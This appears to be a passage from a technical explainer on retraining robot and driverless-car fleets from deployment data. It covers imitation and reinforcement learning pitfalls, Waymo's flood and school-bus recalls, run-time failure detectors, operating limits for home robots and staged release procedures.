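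Takeovers also complicate reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from how its attempts turn out and not only from a person's example. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a fleet of AgiBot robots this way in *Learning while Deploying*. They gave human corrections the same success or failure label as the rest of the attempt. If a person steadies a tipping teapot and the robot then finishes making the tea, the attempt counts as a success, and some of the credit can go to the movement that tipped the pot. They also found that looking many steps ahead worked less well once the robots were deployed, possibly because those steps mixed the robot's actions with a person's. They shortened the look-ahead to one block of actions.

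Human corrections can be poor too. Physical Intelligence's Recap method (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, *π∗0.6*, 2025) marks every correction as a good action. The researchers note that this is reasonable only if experts always correct well, and concede that takeovers are disruptive and vary in quality. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study by Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI, six people packed phones into boxes by teleoperation, with success rates ranging from 25% to 95%. When the research team trained on takeovers, it dropped the first moments of each one, when operators tend to hesitate or jerk the controls.

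### Copying only the attempts that worked

A common precaution is to train only on successful attempts. This removes obvious errors from the data, but it keeps every risky action that happened to turn out well.

Suppose a robot carries glasses across a kitchen by one of two routes. The short one passes close to the table edge.

| | Short route | Wide route |
|---|---|---|
| Time per glass | 20 seconds | 25 seconds |
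| Chance of a drop | 2% | 0.5% |
| Successes per 1,000 attempts | 980 | 995 |
| Successes per hour | 176 | 143 |
| Drops per hour | 3.6 | 0.7 |

In a training set that contains only successes, the two routes look almost equally good. If the company judges the policy by successes per hour, the short route looks better, even though it breaks five times as many glasses per hour.

Including failures in the training data helps only if the penalty for them is large enough. Recap subtracts one point for each time step and a large fixed penalty for a failed attempt. In the glasses example, the short route has the better expected score unless the penalty for a drop is equivalent to more than about 333 seconds of lost time (the 5 seconds saved, divided by the extra 1.5% chance of a drop). A penalty of that size might be about right for a cheap glass, but it is far too small for a pan of hot oil. A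 single penalty for all failures treats both drops the same as an attempt that ran out of time.

The AgiBot and Tsinghua team tested what happens when robots copy their own successes. Its phone-packing policy started at a 79.2% success rate, which fell to 64.2% after 16 robots had collected data and the policy had trained on their successes with equal weight. This shows that a policy can get worse even when it imitates only its own successful attempts. The researchers measured only the success rate, so the result doesn't show whether the policy had picked up risky shortcuts.

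### Learning the wrong cue

A model can also learn to rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example, a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera can see the light, the model can learn to brake when the light is on. It then predicts the recordings very well but drives badly, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. Training on more recordings from the same car would strengthen the habit.

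In a fleet, the misleading cue may be a particular workstation or operator. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a policy that assembled stools successfully in 63.3% of trials. After the researchers retrained it on takeovers from a single robot, it succeeded in 1.7% of trials on two other robots of the same model. For phone charging, the success rate fell from 15.8% to 0.8%. The researchers suggest that the policy may have overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. When they used the same method with takeovers from eight robots, the stool success rate was 80.0%.

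Variety in the data is worth planning for because it makes false cues less reliable. In the shirt-folding task, the same team made each robot switch between pink, green and blue shirts every five to ten attempts. Recording triggers can reduce this variety by selecting many similar scenes. The surest way to test whether a model relies on a false cue is to change the cue while keeping the task the same, for example by covering the dashboard light or moving the robot to another bench.

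### Losing old skills

Training on new data changes the same weights that store old skills. A policy that spends a week learning to fold towels may become worse at pouring drinks, even though nobody gave it a bad example of pouring. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It is one of several possible causes of regressions, some of which reach public roads. Waymo's cars, for example, regressed in how they handled stopped school buses.

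The usual defence is to retrain from the original model each time, as Grannen and colleagues did with their library robot. Amin and colleagues found that this helped avoid drift over several rounds, and *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts Recap for a shop humanoid, uses the same method. But each round can still damage skills that are missing from the new data.

Wang and colleagues instead continued training from the latest policy and used other safeguards. They drew about half of each training batch from older data, and during live training they froze the part of the model that handles images and language. Their single policy covered eight tasks. It kept scoring high on the four easier tasks while improving on the four harder ones. But the robots practised all eight throughout, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a fleet retains skills it stops using.

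The AgiBot and Tsinghua team kept only a rolling window of recent successes. Its published settings imply that the window held about 2,400 phone-packing attempts, but the fleet made 9,834 attempts in a single day, so a rare success from the morning could drop out of the training data by evening. It would be sensible for a real fleet to keep such examples permanently, especially those involving hazards.

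### Closed-loop training for driving

Driving companies can use closed-loop training, in which a policy drives a simulated car and learns from the consequences of its own actions, including its mistakes. This gives the policy practice in situations that careful human drivers avoid.

Waymo tried this on a large scale in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu and colleagues, 2022), which combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving. Imitation kept the driving humanlike, and a simple reward penalised collisions and leaving the road. Imitation alone did well in easy scenarios, but the combined method reduced failures by more than 38% in the hardest ones.

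Newer work applies the idea to models that drive directly from camera images. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains such a policy by reinforcement learning inside photorealistic reconstructions of real streets. The policy collided about a third as often as policies trained by imitation. *RoaD* (2025) is closer to DAgger. Its policy drives in simulation with some guidance towards good behaviour, and engineers then use those drives as new demonstrations. This reduced collisions by 54% in one realistic simulator. Waymo's current loop, with its Critic and simulator, follows the same principle.

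All of these driving papers count collisions, and the reinforcement-learning ones also penalise them during training. Their main weakness is that the crashes are simulated, so the results depend on how realistic the simulated traffic is. For example, a policy might learn to force its way into gaps because the simulated drivers always yield.

### Three experiments with real robots

Contact is hard to simulate, so robot researchers do more of this training on real machines. The three experiments below all used two-armed robots that don't walk.

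| | Recap | Learning While Deploying | Collective Experience Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Amin and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | *Learning from Fleet Experience* |
| Tasks | Espresso, laundry, cardboard boxes | Restocking shops, tea, juice, cocktails, packing shoes | Flowers, shirts, phone charging, stools, packing phones |
| Human help during retraining | Outcome labels, resets and takeovers | Outcome labels and takeovers | Outcome labels and resets |
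| Task success | Failures roughly halved on the hardest tasks | Average score rose from 0.76 to 0.95 | Average success rose from 81.0% to 97.3% |
| Speed | Output per hour more than doubled on the hardest tasks | Long tasks took about 24 seconds less | Not compared |
| Separate count of unsafe contact, damage or falls | None | None | None |

Physical Intelligence's Recap method trains a second model, called a value function, to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. If an action brings success closer than the value function predicted, the software labels the action positive. Otherwise, it labels the action negative. The policy trains on both kinds of action with the labels attached, and in use the software always requests a positive action. The policy can therefore learn from failures without copying them.

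For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds without human corrections, and output per hour rose by 50%. Box assembly, which was harder, used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human takeovers in each round. Output fell after the first round, so a company that had released that version would have made its customers' robots slower. Output then doubled after the second round.

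In another test, the researchers tried to correct a single fault, folding shirts with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. This is encouraging because the correction took no new demonstrations. But the test used one orange shirt from one starting position, and the researchers didn't check whether the policy had become worse at anything else.

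Recap's results include some damage, because dropping the coffee holder or spilling coffee counted as a failure in the espresso task. They also include attempts that took too long, which caused most of the failures in box assembly. The fact that failures halved therefore doesn't show whether the robot spilled less or just finished sooner. The setting that controls how hard the software pushes the policy towards positive actions also deserves a safety review, because the researchers warn that high values can produce aggressive behaviour. They mostly avoided this by adjusting the threshold for a positive label instead.

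In *Learning While Deploying*, AgiBot's team began with 652.5 hours of existing data. More than a third of it showed failures, including 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways for the task to go wrong. Training on this data raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.88. Sixteen robots then worked for four hours, which produced about 60 hours of new experience and raised the score to 0.95. Most of the second gain came from the four long tasks, where the average rose from 0.79 to 0.91.

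The fleet received a new policy every 50 training steps. A new version typically took 38 seconds to reach a robot, which loaded it between attempts. This is much closer to live updating than to the versioned releases of commercial fleets, and the researchers describe no safety test between versions. Updating without one may be acceptable in a trial where people are standing by to take over, but not in a customer's kitchen.

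The tasks included slicing fruit and pouring hot water, but the researchers scored only how well the robots completed each step and how long they took. On the long tasks, a step with a minor imperfection or one retry earned half a point. A robot could therefore reach across someone's arm to get the kettle and still earn full marks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety.

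Collective Experience Learning, from a team at AgiBot and Tsinghua, was designed to avoid relying on expert corrections, since the need for them grows with the fleet. The team first trained each policy on demonstrations and takeovers. After that, operators only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. When a robot failed, the software took up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end and searched the fleet's successful attempts for the ten most similar moments. The policy then trained more often on what the successful robots had done in those moments. With 16 robots packing phones, the success rate was 86.7% with this search, compared with 64.2% when the policy copied all successes equally.

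The researchers tested every policy 120 times on two robots that had contributed no training data. The results for phone packing depended heavily on the size of the fleet:

| Robots collecting data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 79.2% |
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more data. The four- and eight-robot fleets ended up with a worse policy than they started with, perhaps because they had too few successes to cover the ways they failed. A company with a small pilot fleet could therefore run the whole loop correctly and still make its robots worse. The figure for 96 robots comes from two failures in 120 trials, which is consistent with a true failure rate from about 0.5% to 6%. The policy plans 30 control steps at a time, so packing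 a phone takes roughly 117 decisions, and the example of *T* = 100 is realistic for this kind of work.

More frequent updates didn't always help either. With 16 robots, sending out a new policy every 500 training steps gave the 86.7% result, while sending one every 100 steps gave 75.0%.

The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour for lunch. The team recorded 30 faults on 22 robots. After grouping faults that shared a cause, they counted one fault event every 22 minutes across the fleet. Nineteen of the 30 faults began with computers or the network, nine with hardware such as joints or batteries, and two with robots that weren't ready. The fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time to these faults because the other robots carried on.

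This fault rate measures reliability, not safety. It includes lost network connections but would not include a robot that hit an operator's hand and kept working. Some faults can still become dangerous. Cloud servers computed the robots' movements, so after a crash and restart, a robot could receive a command meant for its earlier position. The system prevents this by tagging each command and discarding any addressed to the process that ran before the crash.

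As in the espresso task, the success criteria count some damage as failure. A robot failed the stool task if it poked the table, and the flower task if it knocked over the vase. Operators also monitored the robots' safety during the run, but the researchers don't report how often the operators had to step in. Recording this would have taken little extra work, because a person was already labelling every attempt. A second label for hard contact, damage or an emergency stop would show whether a policy that succeeds more often also does less harm.

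## Recognising conditions the fleet has not learned

However well a company retrains its policy, its machines will eventually meet conditions their data did not cover. A policy shown an image unlike any in its training set will still output a steering angle or a grip, and that output may look no different from a good one. Companies therefore restrict where and when their machines work. They also need the machines to recognise unfamiliar conditions within those limits and respond safely.

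### Kinds of distribution shift

A fleet meets several kinds of distribution shift, and each calls for a different defence.

| What changes | Example for a car | Example for a robot | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | A new city with unfamiliar junctions | A kitchen with an unfamiliar type of tap | Testing there before work starts |
| Weather and lighting | Heavy rain | Low sun on a shiny worktop | Forecasts, sensors and restrictions |
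| Rare events | A flooded underpass | A burst pipe | Detection on the spot and a safe state |
| People's behaviour | Pedestrians learn that the cars yield, and step out more often | Children start handing toys to the robot | Comparing recent logs with older ones |
| The fleet itself | Hundreds of cars stop in one district at once | Robots pack shelves more tightly than people did | Testing the fleet as a whole |

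Changes in people's behaviour are hard to detect because the scene can look the same as before. Let *x* be what the machine senses and *y* what happens next. A new city mainly changes *p*(*x*), how often each kind of scene occurs. When pedestrians grow bolder, *p*(*y* | *x*) changes, because they act differently in the same scene. Software that looks for unusual images will not flag a person waiting at the kerb, so the company has to compare its model's predictions with what people did next, as Tesla does in shadow mode.

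A fleet also shifts its own data with every release, since a new policy makes different small errors and these can compound.

### How operating limits work

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, sets out the operating limits that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved in November 2025. Within a mapped area, the cars may use freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks at any speed limit, at any hour, and in all rain and fog. The only weather the limits rule out for driverless cars is widespread snow or ice on the road, so they do not exclude flooded streets.

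Waymo also sets narrower limits that it can change itself. The letter allows the company to restrict some or all of its cars at certain times, near certain road features or in certain weather. A regulator may take months to approve a change to the wider limits, but Waymo can tighten its own within hours. Anyone judging whether a fleet is run safely should therefore ask for the company's own limits and a record of when they changed.

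The company can enforce many of these limits without relying on the car to recognise them. Cars will not plan routes along a road marked as closed on their maps, and staff can keep them out of areas at risk from a forecast storm. For conditions these controls miss, Waymo designs the car to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's name for a safe state. This last safeguard works only if the car recognises that it has left its limits.

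Waymo widens the limits to a new area by first testing its driving there, then starting driverless operation and continuing to monitor it. The November 2025 approval added San Diego and Sacramento, among other places, and in January 2026 Waymo asked the Commission to approve a passenger safety plan updated to match. Companies can also widen limits too early. NHTSA's file on the construction-zone recall records that Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, 2026, and by November it had left them again.

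### A flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Next Web reported that the flood swept the car into a creek, and Transport Topics placed the incident in San Antonio.

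Waymo described the defect as a fault in how the car responds after detecting a potentially impassable lane. On faster roads, it may slow down but not stop. The Next Web attributed this to the lack of a firm rule to stop for water, but the filing does not explain the behaviour. Slowing is a reasonable response to many uncertain hazards because the sensors collect better data as the car approaches. It helps much less with floodwater because cameras and lidar mostly detect the surface, not the depth.

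Detecting a hazard and responding to it correctly therefore need separate tests. Engineers can test detection by replaying recordings and counting how often the software flags the water, a test the San Antonio car would have passed. Testing the response requires a closed-loop simulation or a test track.

They also need to decide how sure the car must be before it stops. Suppose that driving into deep water is 100 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, and count the harm of an unnecessary stop as 1. If *q* is the probability that the water is too deep, the expected harm is 100*q* for driving on and at most 1 for stopping. The car should therefore stop whenever *q* is above about 1%. Stopping only when *q* is above 50% would be far too risky.

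The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The recall filing described these restrictions as an interim remedy, with the final one still in development. In its May 11 reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

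The interim restrictions soon proved insufficient. In May, another empty Waymo car encountered a flooded road in Atlanta. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo said the roads there had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any flash-flood warning, watch or advisory. Waymo used those alerts, among other signals, to prepare its fleet, so a restriction that depended on them could come too late. Waymo also said the car had "stopped", and footage described in Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) showed a Waymo in Atlanta stopped in water almost up to its headlights.

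In San Francisco that November, water from manholes flooded two lanes, and a Waymo correctly stopped in front of it, but in one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). After several of its cars had caused jams, Waymo paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). It agreed to pause again the following Monday, before the next storm arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Seven months after San Antonio, Waymo still relied on withdrawing its cars when it expected floods.

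Withdrawing the cars is the right short-term response, but cars that stay away from floods record little of the data needed for a lasting one. Waymo would have to get that data from simulation, test tracks or drives with a person at the wheel.

### Dark traffic lights and emergency scenes

The power cut that stalled Waymo's cars in December 2025 affected 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) reported that some of the cars stopped in the middle of intersections, so other drivers had to swerve around them.

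The cars already treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The delays came partly from a backlog of confirmation requests to remote staff. Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages but had not been tested at this scale.

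Waymo's remedy was to send the cars information about regional power outages, so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with less delay. This should reduce requests for help, but like the flood restrictions, it depends on outside information arriving in time. A fleet operator should also simulate the whole event, with every car in a district requesting help in the same ten minutes.

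In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, head of the US regulator NHTSA, wrote to the industry about a related problem, a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency services. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reported that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and flashing lights. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", a safety engineering term for a design that is inadequate for the situation even though nothing has broken. NHTSA planned to meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. It named no companies or incidents, and it specified no penalties, according to Popa's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026).

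Waymo's hand-signal recall in November shows that the software has to retain a police officer's order to stop, which still applies when the officer is out of sight. The cars could stop when an officer signalled but might not stay stopped, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, where it discarded the pedestrian's tracking history each time it reclassified her.

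In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan raises harder cases. The person waving the car through a red light may not be an officer, or an officer may direct it onto a freeway that it is not allowed to use. Engineers have to decide in advance which instruction takes priority. Robot makers face the same question when a firefighter, a guest or a child tells a robot to move. Some emergencies are easier to handle indoors, because a warehouse can connect its fire alarm directly to the robots instead of relying on them to recognise smoke.

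### Detecting a robot's failures as they happen

Maps and weather alerts cannot help a robot avoid objects it would struggle to handle, such as an awkwardly shaped mug, so researchers have developed run-time failure detectors, which monitor a robot while it works and raise an alarm when it seems likely to fail. The simplest kind checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, but it raises alarms about harmless novelties such as a new tablecloth and misses failures in familiar scenes. Another kind samples several possible movements from the policy and measures how much they differ. This can reveal uncertainty, but it can miss errors when the policy is confidently wrong, because the movements will be much the same every time.

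For vision-language-action models, a detector can also use the numbers the model computes internally before it moves. In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on these numbers, recorded during both successful and failed attempts, to output a single score for how likely an attempt was to fail. They found that failures on different tasks produced similar patterns in these numbers, so the detector could pick up failures on tasks it had not been trained on, both in simulation and with real robot arms. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a detector for policies trained by imitation can learn from successful attempts alone, which matters when failures are too dangerous to collect on purpose.

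Both teams set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method. In a simple version, engineers record 99 successful attempts, note the highest score in each and rank these peaks from lowest to highest. If the alarm goes off only when a score exceeds the 98th peak, a new successful attempt will trigger it at most 2% of the time. With fewer than 49 recordings, the engineers could not guarantee a rate that low.

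This guarantee covers false alarms, not how many failures the detector catches. It holds only if the new attempt comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, so it does not apply in an unfamiliar kitchen, where the detector is most needed. Retraining causes a further problem for a detector that reads a model's internal numbers, because it changes those numbers. The company should recalibrate the detector, and probably retrain it, before every release.

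Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a fleet performs 10,000 tasks, and its detector catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm on 2% of successful tasks. The right-hand column shows the same detector after the policy has improved tenfold.

| | 1% of tasks fail | 0.1% of tasks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 10 |
| True alarms | 95 | 9.5 |
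| Missed failures | 5 | 0.5 |
| False alarms | 198 | about 200 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 32% | 5% |

At first, about two in three alarms are false. If a remote worker spends two minutes on each of the 293 alarms, the fleet needs nearly ten hours of staff time for every 10,000 tasks. Once the policy has improved, about 19 in 20 alarms are false, and staff may start to dismiss them without checking them. To keep the original proportion of false alarms, the false-alarm rate would have to fall tenfold as well, to 0.2%.

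The 2% applies to a whole task, but a detector may run at every decision. Packing a phone took AgiBot's robots roughly 117 decisions. If false alarms were independent, the detector could raise one on only about one decision in 5,800 to stay within the 2%. In practice, successive scores are closely related, so engineers should measure the false-alarm rate over whole tasks.

Companies can tolerate more false alarms if the first response causes little disruption. A robot might pause and look again after a weak alarm, and call a person only if the score stays high. When the robot is handling a pan of hot oil, a lower threshold would be sensible, despite the extra interruptions. The alarm also has to come early enough for the robot to act. A test may count a failure as detected even if the alarm comes as a glass hits the floor. If the robot needs two seconds to put the glass down, the useful figure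 is the share of failures detected at least two seconds ahead.

### Operating limits for a home robot

A home robot's limits have to cover objects and people as well as places. The draft below is for a tidying robot, and its numbers are starting points for testing.

| | Draft limit | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | Kitchen and living room; no stairs, bathrooms or balconies | A map made when the robot is installed |
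| People | No handling of objects within 1 metre of a person, or with a small child in the room | A person detector separate from the policy |
| Objects | Only items on an approved list; nothing sharp, hot or above 2 kg | Recognition by camera, and a weight check in the wrist |
| Tasks | Clearing dishes, wiping tables and folding laundry; no cooking or personal care | Refusing other requests |
| Speed and force | Hand speed below 0.5 m/s, with a cap on grip force | Motor controls that the policy cannot override |
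| Conditions | Lights on, floor dry and battery above 20% | Checks before and during each task |
| Outside the limits | Put the object down, move clear of doorways and sit | A tested routine that works without a network |

The robot can measure its position, speed and load directly, so those limits are fairly easy to enforce. Limits involving children, sharp objects and wet floors depend on recognition, which can fail in the very conditions they are meant to exclude. A list of approved objects is therefore safer than a list of banned ones, because the robot leaves alone anything it cannot identify. If asked to clear a table, the robot would take the plates and leave the carving knife and the lit candle for the resident.

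The company could widen these limits one item at a time, for example by adding wine glasses after supervised trials in paid test homes. It should also log what the robot refuses to do. With the household's consent, a robot can photograph a knife without picking it up, so it can collect some data about conditions outside its limits. Waymo collects much less of this kind of data about floods because it keeps its cars away from them.

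### Stopping a two-legged robot

In the last row of the draft, the robot sits because a two-legged machine must work continuously to stand still. A 70 kg robot can be treated as a rigid pole with its weight a metre above the ankles. If it stopped balancing while leaning by one degree, it would pass 30 degrees about 1.3 seconds later, too soon for a remote worker to help. A full collapse could release nearly 690 joules, as much as a 7 kg bowling ball dropped from 10 metres. Lowering the weight to half a metre first would halve that energy.

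Agility Robotics has built a response of this kind into Digit 5, a humanoid unveiled in September 2026. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that the robot monitors its surroundings for people and can move out of the way, stop or sit down. In Agility's promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Pras Velagapudi, the company's technology chief, said the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects. A video of one encounter is weak evidence of reliability, so a buyer should ask how often the robot fails to detect someone crouching or partly hidden.

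Kneeling also requires working legs and balance. It suits an undamaged robot that has detected a person in time, but it may be impossible after a knee motor fails. Engineers need another routine for that case, such as a controlled fall away from people. A robot like Digit 5, which can lift up to 50 pounds, may also have to lower a heavy box before or while it kneels. Where the robot kneels matters too, because kneeling in a fire exit would block it, much as the Waymo blocked Oak Street.

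Before approving a task, a company can check for these cases by going through it step by step and asking what the robot would do if it had to stop at each step. Carrying an empty laundry basket across a room would pass this check, but carrying a full one downstairs would fail because the robot has nowhere to kneel or put the basket down halfway.

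## Deciding whether a retrained version may be released

A software release dated August 20, 2025 introduced a regression in Waymo's cars. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars began pulling away from stopped school buses while the buses' red lights were still flashing or their stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side, were still extended. Waymo later recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It reported no collisions linked to the fault.

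### The school-bus regression

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path. The feature had existed before August without causing this problem. Waymo did not specify in its filing whether the change involved retraining, but a retrained prediction model could easily cause the same fault.

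| 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Date of the release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| September 22 | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events and identify the cause |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out a hotfix, ahead of the normal release schedule |
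| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the hotfix across the fleet in steps |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |

To Waymo's credit, its own monitoring found the first event. But another 56 days passed before every car had the fix, and the filing lists no restriction on where or when the cars drove in the meantime. When the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, Waymo declined, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. It believed its updated software already handled these encounters better than human drivers. Waymo responded much faster to floods a few months later, imposing restrictions on the day of the incident.

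### Passes after the fix

Austin ISD counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year in its November 20 letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). Five came after Waymo wrote on November 5 that software updates were in place. In one, the car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

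Those five passes do not show that the hotfix failed, because some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. The district's 19 videos run from August 19 to November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo did not finish installing the hotfix until November 17. Investigators need to know which version each car was running, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for that information.

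Later passes are harder to explain this way. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that Austin's count had reached 23 by late January. On December 19, a month after Waymo finished the rollout, a car drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus.

The pass on January 12, 2026 had a different immediate cause from the fault behind the recall. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Although the lights were flashing and two stop arms were out, an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

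There may be further causes. Waymo's recall covers cars that slowed or stopped and then moved off too early, but according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, an Austin school official said that some had not stopped at all. CBS News reported that after the January incidents, Waymo's safety chief told senators the company was collecting data on different bus lighting patterns with the Austin district. This suggests that the cars also had trouble recognising the signals. Investigators added another case of a car passing a school bus in Austin, on March 25, to their inquiry.

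In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier recall worked. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and will examine both the software fix and the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the rollout of the fix ended. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

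Waymo's cars could have passed a smaller share of the stopped school buses they met after the hotfix, even though most of the incidents came later. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while NHTSA's review stayed open for almost a year after the fix, and school districts had begun looking for Waymos in their bus videos. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had met, which is the number needed to calculate the rate. But the cars kept passing stopped buses after the hotfix, so it did not solve the whole problem.

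### A release procedure

The procedure below combines practices that self-driving companies already use. The right-hand column shows what each step could have revealed about the August release.

| Step | What the company does | Chance of catching the bus fault |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Fixes the exact version under test and lists everything that changed | Fair, if engineers check which features use the new predictions |
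| Replay | Runs the new version on recordings of past incidents and ordinary encounters | Good, if the test continues until the stop arm folds |
| Simulate | Lets the new version act, with other traffic responding | Good, if buses wait for different lengths of time with traffic around them |
| Closed course | Tests real machines on a private track | Fair, if the track includes other priority vehicles |
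| Staged rollout | Sends the version to a small part of the fleet first | Low in a small first stage |
| Stopping rules | Sets in advance which events halt or reverse the rollout | Good once a pass occurs, if illegal passes count as well as crashes |
| Sign-off | Names the person who accepts the remaining risk | None directly, but the signer can demand the missing test |

Freezing has to cover more than the model's weights. NHTSA's request defined Waymo's system as the software, hardware, data and related systems "on or off the vehicle" that contribute to driving. The January pass shows why the freeze should be that broad. The question put to remote staff, the picture they see and the training they get can all affect whether a car moves, so a change to any of them needs testing too. A company can test remote staff by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their live requests and counting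 the mistakes.

Replay was probably the easiest way to catch the August fault. Engineers could have run the new software on old recordings of cars waiting at school buses and checked whether it ever planned to move before the bus folded its stop arm. Traffic in an open-loop replay cannot react to the software's decisions, but here the first wrong decision was enough to reveal the fault. A test that checked only whether the car stopped for the bus would have passed the faulty version, since many of the cars did stop. Waymo's 2026 recall over police hand signals involved the same distinction between stopping and staying stopped.

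The old version handled this situation correctly and left few failures to replay, so recordings of past failures would not have been enough. A regression suite, the set of tests every new version must pass, therefore needs many examples of things the fleet already does well.

Releasing a new version in stages helps most with common faults. Suppose a fleet meets 3,000 stopped school buses a week, and a new version drives past one in every 500. The whole fleet would make about six errors a week. A first stage with 5% of the cars would meet only 150 buses a week and average 0.6 errors over two weeks, so it would have about a 55% chance of making none. A stage that ran in July, when most schools are closed, would meet hardly any school buses. For rare but serious situations, the company needs to arrange the encounters itself, on a track or with a safety driver.

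### Stopping rules and signatures

A company should write its stopping rules before the rollout begins, when nobody is trying to save a release that has gone wrong. Some events, such as illegally passing a school bus, should stop the rollout after a single case, because a rule based only on crashes would never have halted the August release. The car's log contains its speed and, if the software recognised it, the position of the stop arm, so a simple program can search every drive for cars that moved too soon.

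Other rules have to use rates. For example, if a fleet has 2,000 home robots and their current version drops four objects per 1,000 tasks, the maker might widen the release of a retrained version as follows.

| Stage | Robots | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Test homes with staff in the room | 10 | 2,000 tasks, including every hazardous task the robot may do |
| Paid volunteers' homes | 40 | Two weeks with no single-event stop and fewer than 60 drops |
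| Early group of customers | 200 | Another two weeks under the same rules, with the limit on drops scaled up |
| Whole fleet | 2,000 | Continued monitoring |

If each of the 40 robots does 20 tasks a day, they complete 11,200 tasks in two weeks, and the old version would drop about 45 objects. It would drop 60 or more by chance only about 2% of the time. A version that doubled the drop rate would almost always trigger the rule, but one that raised it by a quarter would do so only about a third of the time. These figures assume that drops are independent, but one cluttered kitchen may account for many of them, so the maker should also look at each home separately and choose volunteers with different layouts, pets and lighting.

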